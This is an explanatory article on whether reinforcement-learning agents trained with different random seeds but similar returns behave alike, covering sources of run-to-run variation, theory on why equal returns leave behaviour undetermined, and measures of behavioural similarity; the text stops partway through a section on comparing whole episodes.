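# Whether reinforcement-learning agents with similar returns behave alike across random seeds

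## Policies, returns and random seeds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided only by a numerical reward. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot or a market. The environment responds, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists uses that include games, robotics, driving, health care and the fine-tuning of large language models.

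Training uses random numbers at nearly every stage. Training the same agent twice and changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, usually produces two different neural networks. The two often earn about the same reward but may still behave differently. Researchers usually report a score averaged over several seeds, which cannot show whether the agents behave alike.

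### The vocabulary, in one small maze

In a simple example, an agent moves around a three-by-three grid, starting in the bottom-left corner, and the goal is the top-right corner. The *state* is the agent's current situation, here the square it stands on. The *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The *reward* is 1 for the move that reaches the goal and 0 for every other move. In bigger problems, the state may be a screen image or the angles of a robot's joints. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) also covers the harder case where the agent observes only part of the state.

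A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, either directly or by giving each action a probability. In modern systems it is usually a neural network. In the maze, one policy is "go right until you hit the wall, then go up", and another is "go up until you hit the wall, then go right".

The *return* is the total reward over an episode, here one trip from start to goal. It usually includes a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a four-move trip has a return of 0.99³, or about 0.970, while a ten-move trip has a return of about 0.914. The reward scheme comes from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), in which an agent learned to reach the goal of a larger maze in 15 to 17 steps, for a return of about 0.84 to 0.86. When the environment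 or the policy involves chance, a policy's return means its average return over many episodes.

The *value* V(s) of a state is the expected return from following a policy from that state onwards. The value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and then following the policy. For the right-first policy at the start, Q is 0.970 for going right and 0.99⁴, about 0.961, for bumping into the left wall, because the bump wastes a move. The *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than following the policy in that state. It is exactly 0 for going right and about −0.01 for the bump. Going up also has an advantage of 0, which is why the maze has more than one best policy.

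*Occupancy* is the share of time a policy spends in each state. The right-first policy spends a quarter of its moves on each of four squares: the start, bottom middle, bottom right and middle right. Theorists often weight early visits more heavily, using the same discount factor, and they also measure occupancy for state-action pairs. In *Policy as Data* (2026), the occupancy of a pair is the occupancy of the state times the probability that the policy picks that action there. Occupancy matters because expected return is an average of reward weighted by occupancy. *AutoQD* (2025) treats occupancy as a complete description of a policy's behaviour, since under standard assumptions no two policies have the same occupancy. This requires every state to get some visits. The right-first policy never enters the centre square from the usual start, so its occupancy from that start doesn't show which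 action it would take there.

There are two main ways to train a policy. Value-based methods train a network to estimate Q and then choose the action with the highest estimate. In deep Q-learning, the best-known example, each update moves the estimate for a state and action towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent acts for a while, the program estimates the advantage of each action taken, and an update raises the probability of the actions that did better than usual. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method, also limits how far one update can move the policy. In both cases the agent's own actions produce the data it learns from.

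### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

Computers generate "random" numbers with a fixed procedure, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. In a typical training program, that sequence determines the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions the agent tries, and the order in which training draws on stored experience. If the environment has random elements, such as starting positions or level layouts, a seed determines those too. Patterson and colleagues group these sources of variation into nature, meaning the agent's initial weights, and nurture, meaning the data it encounters.

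What the random seed controls depends on the training method. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms trained by imitation, not reward, compared policies trained from scratch with policies built on a pretrained network. The seed set the initial weights of the policies trained from scratch. It affected only sampling order and noise for the pretrained policies, because every run began from the same network.

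Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of each of these sources of randomness. They wrote a version of deep Q-learning with a separate seed for each source and trained it on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million time steps, varying one source at a time and holding the others fixed. Each row below covers five runs.

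| What differed between the runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation, as share of mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Order of arithmetic on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 12% |
| Chance in the game itself | 29.0 | 38% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 17% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 44% |
| Which stored experiences training drew | 132.8 | 7% |

The ranking is rough, since five runs are few and the test could not separate the effect of initial weights from that of exploration. When the same researchers scored each run at its best point instead of its last, the figure in the bottom row rose from 7% to 21%, largely because of one outlying run. The row for chance in the game also comes from a different version of Breakout, which sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, so its low mean is not comparable with the others. In every row, though, the runs start close together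 and drift apart over time. A small difference changes an action, which changes the data, which changes the next update, an effect that Nagarajan and colleagues call cascading.

Arithmetic order differs from the other rows because no seed controls it. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its last digit. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different answers. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one execution to the next. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit in the initial weights led to a very different final network.

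Hardware also affects results. Nagarajan and colleagues ran the same fully deterministic program on two machines and got a different learning curve on each, though each machine reproduced its own curve exactly. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) points out that a faster machine completes more steps if runs stop after a set time instead of a set number of steps.

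Simulators also add timing noise. Many robotics set-ups pass actions and observations between separate programs, so an action can arrive several physics steps late, and the delay varies. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, built a version of the Gazebo robot simulator that runs everything in one process, without message-passing. They then tested whether training had become repeatable on a task where a simulated drone had to hover. They ran PPO five times with one seed and five times with five different seeds, for 500,000 steps per run, and kept the hardware, the settings and the environment's own seed the same. Every 50,000 steps they saved a copy of the policy (a *checkpoint*) and scored it on the same 20 episodes.

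The five same-seed runs produced identical checkpoints, including every network weight, and each had a final return of 18.43. Among the runs with different seeds, no checkpoints matched, and the final return averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the mean. Only the training seed differed between these runs, so it must account for all of that spread.

The test does not show how differently the five drones flew. Two networks with different weights can compute nearly the same function, so different weights don't guarantee different behaviour.

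Not all training is this consistent when a seed is repeated. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained a PPO agent to pick Taiwanese shares, using 100 seeds, and repeated one seed five times on one device. The repeats started from bit-identical weights, yet their profits over the test period ranged from 83 percentage points below a passive benchmark to 307 points above it. This range was 70% as wide as the range across all 100 seeds. Lin and colleagues trace the divergence to the order of arithmetic on the graphics processor. They suggest, but did not measure, that tiny rounding differences change which shares make the agent's top fifteen, and that training then amplifies the change.

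So a difference between "two seeds" may have little to do with the seed. The seed causes all of the difference in a set-up like the drone simulator, but in one like the share-picker, two runs with the same seed can differ almost as much as two runs with different seeds. It is safer to compare *runs*. A run is one complete execution of training that yields one policy, whatever made it differ from other runs.

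### Rollouts, checkpoints and runs

Reinforcement-learning results can vary across rollouts of a fixed policy, across time within a run, and across runs. These kinds of variation are easy to confuse, and Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) treat them as separate axes in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

A *rollout* is one episode played by a trained policy. Two rollouts of the same policy can differ considerably if the policy chooses actions randomly or the environment is random. If one video from each of two agents shows different behaviour, this randomness may be the only cause. The robot-arm study tested the same checkpoints repeatedly as well as training new ones, so it could compare variation between rollouts with variation between seeds. For one pretrained policy, π₀.₅, it found no detectable difference between models trained with different seeds. For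 another, SmolVLA, models trained with different seeds differed in whether the arm started moving at all.

Checkpoints vary because a policy may improve, collapse and recover within a single run. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) note in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* that some software libraries return the last checkpoint, while others return the one that scored best on training data or on separate test episodes. In their experiments with PPO on seven simulated control tasks, these common rules could select a policy considerably worse than the best one in the run. The choice also mattered in one variant of the share-picking experiment, where the median profit over eight runs was 430% with checkpoints chosen on validation data and 168% with the final ones.

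Only variation between training runs shows whether separately trained agents behave alike. To isolate it, an experimenter has to collect many rollouts of each policy, preferably from the same starting states, and choose the checkpoint by the same rule in every run. Otherwise, an apparent difference between runs may come from chance variation between rollouts or from checkpoints taken at better or worse points in training.

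### The question

Two policies are *return-matched* if they come from separate runs of one algorithm on one task and their average returns differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. How alike are such policies, in which states, and by which measure?

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the core of this a formula:

E over s ~ μ of D(π₁(·|s), π₂(·|s))

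This quantity is the average distance D between the two policies' action probabilities, taken over states s drawn from a *reference distribution* μ. D can be any measure of distance. For μ, Hussing and colleagues use the average occupancy of the policies that the algorithm produces, so that states no trained agent reaches don't count. They also note that consistency is worthless without a condition on return, because an algorithm that always produced the same useless policy would be perfectly consistent.

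Even in the three-by-three maze, the answer depends on how one fills each blank in the question. The right-first and up-first policies have exactly the same return. Their routes share only the starting square, where each policy spends a quarter of its time. They always disagree there, but they choose the same action half the time when agreement is averaged over all the squares that either policy visits, weighted by occupancy.

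The gap in return between two agents is a poor substitute for any of these measures of behaviour. Lin and colleagues compared all 4,950 pairs among their hundred share-picking agents and found almost no correlation (−0.035) between the difference in two agents' holdings and the difference in their profits. This result comes from one noisy market, where luck strongly affects profit, and the link might be closer in a task with steadier rewards.

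Variation between seeds has its clearest practical consequences in debugging. Suppose an engineer changes the reward, retrains, and sees the agent behave better. If retraining without the change would have altered the behaviour just as much, the engineer can't attribute the improvement to the new reward. For example, *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models under two reward objectives, with three seeds each, and scored a behavioural trait. Under one objective the score was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its sign varied between runs, and the variation between runs exceeded the difference between the objectives.

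Safety testing has a similar problem because a test covers only one trained policy. If the developer retrains, even with the same code and the same final score, the old result applies to the new policy only to the extent that the two act alike in the situations that matter. Hussing and colleagues raise the same worry about routine updates to language models, after which users might find a model's tone or safety different.

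Differences across seeds limit what anyone can conclude about an algorithm from studying a single agent. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and a trained agent to one rat. A careful study of one rat may reveal a good deal about that rat, but researchers would have to study more rats to support a claim about the subspecies.

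## Why equal returns leave behaviour undetermined

A return is one number, but fully describing a policy takes many. In the three-by-three maze, a policy assigns a probability to each of four actions in each of the eight squares outside the goal. The four probabilities in a square must add up to 1, which leaves three free numbers per square, or 24 in total. Fixing the return usually removes only one of those 24 degrees of freedom. Requiring the highest return is more restrictive because it rules out every wasted move, but right and up are still equally good in four of the squares, and a policy can mix them there in any proportion.

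### Many occupancies, one return

Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, write the expected return, an occupancy-weighted average of reward, in this form:

return = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the discounted occupancy of a state-action pair, r(s, a) is its reward, and the sum covers all pairs. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the total discounted number of steps, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. If an episode ends early, the agent is assumed to stay in its final state with zero reward.

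A table of numbers is the occupancy of some policy exactly when the time spent in each state equals the time from episodes that start there plus the discounted time from arrivals out of other states. This condition is linear, so any weighted average of two possible occupancies is also possible. The return is linear too, so if two occupancies give the same return, every weighted average of them also gives that return. A task with two optimal occupancies therefore has infinitely many.

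The number of routes also grows quickly with the size of the task. In a five-by-five maze, the shortest trip from corner to corner takes four moves right and four moves up, in any order. This gives 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 shortest routes, each with a return of 0.99⁷, or about 0.932. With ten moves in each direction, there are 184,756 shortest routes.

There are far more optimal policies than optimal routes, because a policy also covers squares that its route misses. In the five-by-five maze, right and up are equally good in 16 squares. A deterministic policy can choose either in each of these squares, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic policies are optimal from every starting square. They all have the same value function, Q*. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes exact value iteration, which converges to Q* from any initial estimate and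 multiplies the largest error by at most γ on every sweep. Two runs could therefore both learn Q* perfectly and still disagree in all 16 tied squares if they broke the ties differently.

Equal average returns can also come from different spreads of outcomes. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) presents a task in which one action always returns 2 and another returns 4 or 0 with equal probability. Both actions are optimal because both average 2, but an agent that takes the second gets nothing half the time.

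### The performance difference lemma

How much can two policies differ before their returns do? The standard tool for answering this is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved. For any two policies π and π′ with the same starting states:

return of π − return of π′ = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A′(s, a)

A′ is the advantage function of π′. The average is over the states π visits, weighted by π's discounted occupancy, and over the actions π takes in them.

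This holds because π can replace π′ one move at a time. If π makes the first move and π′ makes the rest, the expected return differs from that of π′ alone by the advantage of the first move. If π also makes the second move, the expected return changes again by the discounted advantage of that move. Once π makes every move, the sum of these changes is the difference in return between the two policies.

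The lemma is easy to check in the small maze. Let π′ be the right-first policy, with a return of 0.9703. Let π be the same policy except that it bumps into the left wall half the time on the starting square. A bump has an advantage of −0.0097, so the average advantage on that square is −0.00485. The agent spends 1/(1 − 0.99/2), or about 1.98, discounted steps there. The lemma therefore gives a loss of 1.98 × 0.00485, or about 0.0096, and computing the return of π directly gives the same loss.

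One consequence is that π and π′ have equal returns if π only takes actions with zero advantage under π′. This is why the right-first and up-first policies tie. If π′ is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, so π can match it only by taking actions with zero advantage. Most trained policies are not optimal, though, and gains and losses between them can cancel. For example, one racing agent might be faster than another through the first half of a course and slower through the second, and finish with the same score.

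The lemma also limits how much return small deviations can lose. If every action π takes is at most 0.001 worse in value than following π′, and γ = 0.99, then π loses at most 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1 in return, even if it acts differently from π′ in every state. A task with two buttons reaches this limit exactly. One button gives a reward of 1 on every step and the other gives 0.999. Always pressing the first gives a return of 100, and always pressing the second gives 99.9. Two agents that follow these policies never choose the same action, yet their returns differ by only 0.1%. The 7% spread between seeds in the hovering-drone experiment would hide a difference this small.

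A loss of 0.1 is negligible when returns run up to 100, but it would be more than a tenth of the best possible return in the maze. The limit also grows with the agent's horizon. With γ = 0.999, the same 0.001 per action allows a loss of 1.

Because the return weights states by occupancy, serious mistakes in rare states barely affect it. Suppose an agent spends one hundred-thousandth of its discounted time in some emergency state, and its action there lowers the value by 10. With γ = 0.99, the loss in return is 100 × 0.00001 × 10 = 0.01. Kakade and Langford saw this insensitivity to unlikely states as a basic problem for policy-gradient methods, since an agent may need to improve in those states before it can do well overall. It is equally a problem when comparing agents by their returns, because two agents could handle the emergency in opposite ways and still have nearly the same return.

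### The action gap

Value-based agents choose the action with the highest estimated value, so small estimation errors can determine which of several nearly tied actions they choose. The *action gap* in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the second-best. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that an agent is more likely to confuse the two actions when the gap is small, but loses less value by choosing the wrong one.

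*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the fact that an error of at most Λ in each action's score can change the chosen action only where the actions' true scores differ by at most 2Λ. Suppose two actions are worth 1.00 and 0.97. Errors of 0.01 could at worst bring the estimates to 0.99 and 0.98, which keeps them in the same order. Errors of 0.02 could reverse the order by bringing the estimates to 0.98 and 0.99.

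If the errors in two separate runs stay below Λ, the two agents must agree in every state with a gap above 2Λ. They can therefore disagree in at most the share of states with smaller gaps. In the five-by-five maze, 16 of the 24 squares outside the goal have a gap of exactly zero, so two very accurate agents could still disagree in two-thirds of the squares. In the other eight, the gap is about 0.01, so errors below 0.005 would guarantee agreement.

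*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) relates the effect of such errors on the return to the size of the gap between the values of actions, compared with the noise in the value estimates. When the gap is much larger than the noise, the agent usually picks the right action. When it is much smaller, the agent may pick the wrong one but loses almost nothing. The return suffers noticeably only when the gap and the noise are about the same size and neither is small. One would therefore expect differences in behaviour that barely change the return to occur where gaps are small. However, errors can spread from one state's estimate to another's and build up enough to make a clearly bad action look best.

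*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that the action gap measures the value lost by departing from the best action only once. It proposes a "policy gap" instead, which is the smallest difference in value, at a given state, between a policy and any other policy that acts differently there. With the two buttons, the action gap is 0.001. The policy gap is 0.1 if policies must be deterministic, because the only alternative is to press the worse button every time. A small action gap can therefore understate the value lost by repeatedly choosing a worse action, by a factor of up to 100 when γ = 0.99.

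Designers can also widen the gaps. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) introduced modified update rules that do this while preserving optimality, and found that agents performed much better as a result. The rules were meant to raise scores, not to make runs agree, but by the 2Λ argument wider gaps should help with both if the errors don't grow too.

The action gap isn't much help for robots with continuous controls, because a motor torque of 0.501 is usually worth almost exactly as much as one of 0.500. Two controllers would rarely choose identical torques even if they had learned the same movement.

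### Similar occupancy implies similar return, but not the reverse

The formula for return also shows what similar behaviour guarantees. The *total variation distance* between two occupancies is half the sum of the absolute differences between them over all state-action pairs. It is 0 if the occupancies are identical and 1 if they have no pair in common.

If every reward lies between 0 and R, two policies' returns can differ by at most R/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between their discounted state-action distributions. The difference is largest when every pair the first policy visits more often has reward R and every pair the second visits more often has reward 0. The extra fraction of time the first policy spends on the rewarded pairs then equals the distance, and multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) converts it into discounted steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, policies at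 a distance of 0.01 have returns within 1 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The reverse does not hold, because policies with equal returns can have entirely different occupancies. Suppose the small maze sends the agent back to the start each time it reaches the goal, and this continues indefinitely. The right-first and up-first policies both have a return of about 24.6. They act differently on the one square they share, so the total variation distance between their occupancies is 1, the largest possible value.

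A difference in returns can still prove that two policies differ. If one policy has a return of 60 and the other 80, the bound implies that their occupancies are at least 0.2 apart. Similar returns provide no such evidence that two policies are alike.

Total variation exaggerates small differences when states are continuous. Two walking robots whose joint angles differ by a hundredth of a degree at every step never visit exactly the same state, so their distance is 1. *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one occupancy into the other. For the two robots, this distance is tiny. A similar bound applies, with the difference in return at most L/(1 − γ) times the Wasserstein distance, where L is the most the reward can change per unit of distance between state-action pairs.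 The bound is useful when rewards vary smoothly, but weak when a tiny movement can change the reward from full to none. It also doesn't imply that agents with similar returns have similar occupancies.

### Symmetries

Many tasks have several best policies because of symmetry. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines a symmetry as a one-to-one relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the task unchanged. Under a relabelling φ, the probability of moving from φ(s) to φ(s′) after action φ(a) must equal that of moving from s to s′ after action a. Rewards and observations must match in the same way.

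One example is a robot in a room with the goal in the middle. Flipping the room from left to right leaves the task unchanged if the actions "left" and "right" are also swapped, and the same holds for flipping it from top to bottom and swapping "up" and "down". Relabelling a policy in this way produces mirror-image episodes with the same rewards, so the new policy has exactly the same return as the original. In the three-by-three maze, reflection across the diagonal from start to goal swaps "right" with "up" and turns the right-first policy into the up-first one.

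A simulated walker whose left and right sides match could learn to lead with either leg. Whether two such walkers behave "the same" depends on whether mirror images count as different, and the reward gives no basis for deciding. Hu and colleagues observe that nothing makes separately trained agents break a symmetry in the same way. Such differences are often harmless when an agent acts alone, but they matter when agents must coordinate, as in a game that rewards two players only if they pull the same lever.

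### When theory predicts agreement

In theory, every run should produce the same behaviour when a task has one optimal policy, the action gaps are large and training gets close enough to the optimum. A maze with a single corridor is an example. The agents may still differ in states they never reach, because training gives them no information about those states.

Tasks with ties can also have a unique solution if the designer adds an *entropy bonus* to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability across actions. The agent maximises reward plus τ times entropy, where τ, the *temperature*, sets the size of the bonus. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that exactly one policy is optimal at each temperature above zero, including in tasks with continuous states and actions.

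Blending occupancies shows roughly why only one policy can have the highest total of reward and entropy bonus. Suppose two different policies tied for the highest total. A policy whose occupancy is the average of theirs would earn the average of their rewards, but its actions would be less predictable, so its entropy bonus would be larger than the average of theirs. Its total would then be higher than theirs, so the two policies could not have been the best.

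The unique solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q includes future entropy bonuses. In the small maze, it must choose right and up with equal probability on the starting square, because otherwise its mirror image would be a second solution. Two agents with this policy have identical action probabilities, but they take different routes in many episodes because each chooses at random.

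The bonus makes the agent give up some reward to keep its actions varied. An action that is worse by 0.01 still gets 37% as much probability as the best one at a temperature of 0.01, but less than 0.01% as much at 0.001. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the loss shrinks roughly like e^(−Δ/τ) as the temperature τ falls, where Δ is a gap term fixed by the task. At a given temperature, the agent therefore loses less reward in tasks with larger gaps.

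In tasks with finitely many states and actions, lowering the temperature to zero makes the policy settle on a single limit that is optimal for the original task, but which limit it reaches depends on the method. From the bottom-middle square of the small maze, two shortest routes start with up and one starts with right. The standard method's limit favours variety across whole routes, so it goes up about two-thirds of the time. Jhaveri and colleagues propose a variant that estimates values at a lower temperature than the one it acts at, and its limit would choose up and right equally often. With infinitely many states or actions, the standard method may have no limit.

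At low temperatures, small differences in value estimates can also produce large differences in behaviour. Hussing and colleagues prove that if two runs' Q estimates in a state differ by at most δ, the KL divergence between their policies there, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is at most 2δ/τ, where τ is the temperature. With δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the bound is 0.2, which keeps the policies fairly close. With the same δ and τ = 0.001, the bound is 20, which allows the two agents to prefer different actions almost every time.

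### Why real runs may still differ

These results describe ideal solutions, and training may stop well short of them. Kakade and Langford give an example with two states, in which the agent starts out spending 20% of its time in the more valuable one. Policy-gradient training improves its behaviour in the other state first, so the agent visits the valuable state less and learns less there. Its share of time in the valuable state drops as low as one in ten million, and the average reward stays flat for a very long time. Two runs that stop on such a plateau could have equal returns without either being near the optimum.

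An entropy bonus doesn't guarantee convergence either. In *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) found that a popular family of policy-gradient methods with an entropy bonus may never settle on a fixed policy, so the final agent's behaviour could depend on when training stopped. By contrast, they proved that an exact version of trust-region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO, converges to the optimal policy.

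A network with limited capacity may have to act worse in some states to act better in others. The best compromise depends on how much weight each state gets, as Kakade and Langford note for restricted classes of policies. Two runs trained on different mixtures of states could therefore reach different compromises, even if each one learned perfectly from its own data. Without capacity limits, some policy is best from every starting state at once, so the weighting doesn't matter.

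Agents trained with different seeds usually learn from different data, because each agent collects its own. Value networks are unreliable for actions that an agent has rarely tried, and separate runs leave different actions untried. Hussing and colleagues found that raising the temperature alone can make these errors worse. A more random policy puts more weight on unfamiliar actions, so its value estimates depend more on the network's predictions for them.

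## How to measure whether two trained policies behave alike

Suppose two trained agents start at a fork between two parallel corridors, one metre apart. One agent turns left and the other turns right. Each then walks forward nine one-metre steps into a room where the corridors meet. Both get the same return. They choose the same action nine times out of ten, but each spends nine-tenths of the episode in places the other never enters.

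One could compare the actions the agents choose in each state, the states they visit, whole episodes, or hand-picked features such as where they end up.

### Comparing actions

The simplest measure is *action agreement*. For policies that always choose the same action in a given state, the formula is:

agreement = Σ μ(s) · [π₁(s) = π₂(s)]

The bracket is 1 if the two policies choose the same action in state s and 0 otherwise, and μ(s) is the weight of s in the reference distribution. An experimenter needs a set of states and a way to run both policies on each.

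In the corridor example, let μ be the average of the two agents' occupancies, which gives the fork a weight of 0.1 and the two corridors a combined weight of 0.9. If each agent would also walk forward in the corridor it never enters, agreement is 90%. But each agent may have learned little about the other's corridor during training. If each would turn back there, agreement would be 0%, even though their normal episodes would be unchanged. Matching actions by time step instead gives 90% in both cases, but it compares actions taken in different places.

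Agreement can also be high just because one action is very common. If two agents each do nothing in 95% of a game's frames, they agree in 90% of frames even if they never act in the same one. Agreement can be low for identical policies if they choose actions at random. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability agrees with a copy of itself only half the time if the experimenter samples one action from each. Comparing the probabilities directly is better, for example by adding up the smaller of the two policies' probabilities for each action, which gives 1 for identical policies.

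Some differences in actions have no effect on the episode. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, describe a simulated football team with one idle player far from the play. If that player outputs random actions, action-based measures show a large difference between teams that play the same strategy. The problem also appeared in their experiments. In a corner-kick task with eleven players, an algorithm that searches for distinct strategies found 2.7 of them per group of four policies when it compared states, but only 1.0 when it also compared actions.

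*KL divergence* takes account of how strongly each policy prefers each action:

KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) = Σ π₁(a|s) · ln(π₁(a|s) / π₂(a|s))

The sum covers all actions in one state, and the experimenter then averages the result over the reference distribution. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. Researchers often average the two directions, which gives 0.44 here. *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (2022) adds them instead, and applies the same formula to the next states that policies lead to and to their values.

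KL divergence is infinite if one policy never takes an action that the other sometimes takes, so it isn't much use for deterministic policies. It is also very sensitive to the amount of randomness in robot controllers, which usually draw each motor command from a bell curve. If two controllers' average commands differ by 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 when both curves have a standard deviation of 0.1, but 50 when both have a standard deviation of 0.01. The Wasserstein distance between the curves is 0.1 in both cases, which is why *System Neural Diversity* (2023) recommends it.

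The same paper points out that KL divergence violates the triangle inequality, so two policies can each be close to a third and still be far from each other. For example, if three policies have average commands of 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is 0.5 between neighbouring policies but 2 between the outer two. Comparing every run with one reference run therefore doesn't show how far the other runs are from one another.

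Policies with noisier actions also get lower KL scores, even if their average actions are just as far apart. Hussing and colleagues checked for this by also measuring the distance between the actions.

Averaging divergence over states can hide an important difference. Suppose each agent chooses its usual corridor at the fork with probability 0.99, and both behave identically everywhere else. The divergence is 4.5 at the fork and 0 in the corridors, for an average of 0.45. Two policies that choose left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 in every state have almost the same average divergence.

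### Comparing the states that policies visit

Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, define the occupancy of a state over a fixed-length episode as:

d(s) = 1/(T + 1) × Σ Pr(the agent is in s at time t)

The sum runs from time 0 to time T. In the fork example, the total variation distance between the two agents' state occupancies is 0.9, counted over the ten steps at which each agent acts. The distance between their state-action occupancies is 1, because the agents also act differently in the one state they share. With corridors of 99 steps instead of nine, action agreement would rise to 99% and state overlap would fall to 1%.

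Fraschini and colleagues note more generally that policies with nearly identical action distributions can visit very different states, because small differences accumulate over an episode. They cite a result that the KL divergence between two policies' state occupancies is at most the number of steps times the largest divergence between their action distributions in any state. For the agents that choose their usual corridor 99% of the time, this bound is 10 × 4.5 = 45, while the true value is about 4.1. The bound is therefore loose, but averaging the action divergence over states gives 0.45, which is much too low.

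*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) shows that the distance between two discounted state-action occupancies is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the action distributions. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 100, so the bound allows completely separate occupancies even when the action probabilities differ by only 1%.

The paper also shows that two agents can take very different actions and still visit the same states. For example, if buttons A and B both move an agent forward along a single corridor, an agent that always presses A and one that always presses B have an action agreement of zero. They still visit the same squares at the same times, so their state occupancies are identical.

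State occupancy also ignores order and direction. Two agents that walk around the same loop in opposite directions spend the same amount of time as each other in every square. State-action occupancy would distinguish them, but it would also distinguish agents that press different buttons to the same effect.

Experimenters have to estimate occupancy from rollouts. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) includes a simple method that divides each state dimension into ten bins, counts visits, and computes the total variation distance from the counts. The method uses this distance instead of KL divergence because so many bins are empty. If the bins cover every combination of values, a six-dimensional state has a million bins.

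Sparse data makes identical policies look different. Suppose a policy spends equal time in each of 1,000 bins, and an experimenter draws two independent samples of 1,000 states from it. The true distance is 0, but the estimated distance will be about 0.52. With 100,000 states per sample, it is still about 0.06. Other estimators don't use bins. Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing Policy Divergence for Personalized Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, smooths the sampled states into a continuous density, and Fraschini and colleagues use the distances between neighbouring samples. These methods also need enough data, so it helps to check how the result changes with the number of rollouts.

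The Wasserstein distance, which also takes account of how far apart states are, has this formula:

W(d₁, d₂) = smallest possible average of distance(s, s′)

Here each state s from the first occupancy has a partner s′ from the second. The minimum is over all ways of pairing them that use up both occupancies exactly. At the fork, nine-tenths of the occupancy must move one metre sideways, so the distance is 0.9 metres. If the corridors were 50 metres apart, the distance would be 45 metres, while the total variation distance would still be 0.9.

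Fu and colleagues compare the measures on shortest routes across a five-by-five grid. Two routes stay near the diagonal and look similar, while another follows the edge. The two diagonal routes choose different actions in half of the states on their paths. One of them differs from the edge route only at the start, in one-eighth of the states, so action disagreement rates the similar-looking pair as less alike. KL divergence is infinite for both pairs. The Wasserstein distance, summed over the seven squares between start and goal, is 5.7 for the two diagonal routes and 11.3 for the other pair, which matches how they look.

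The Wasserstein distance depends on how the distance between states is defined. If a robot's state combines position in metres with joint angles in radians, converting the angles to degrees makes them count 57 times as much. Nkhumise and colleagues add a distance between states to a distance between actions, so the units of both affect the result. Straight-line distance also doesn't account for walls, and the distance between two screen images may barely change when a small ball moves, even if the game depends on where the ball is.

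### Comparing whole episodes

Another approach is to start both agents in the same state and compare them at each moment:

D = 1/T × Σ distance(s₁ at time t, s₂ at time t)

This comparison needs a simulator that can restore an exact starting state. If the environment has random elements, both agents should face the same random events as far as possible. In the corridor example, the agents' positions differ by one metre at nine of the ten moments, so the average difference is 0.9 metres.

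Hussing and colleagues used a version of this measure that compares actions. They ran policies from separate training runs for 100 steps and summed the distances between their actions at each step. They also started three policies for a simulated running cheetah from the same state and recorded the first 25 steps. The first policy began with a small hop, the second with a walk, and the third with a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. All three were trained with the same method and a standard entropy setting.

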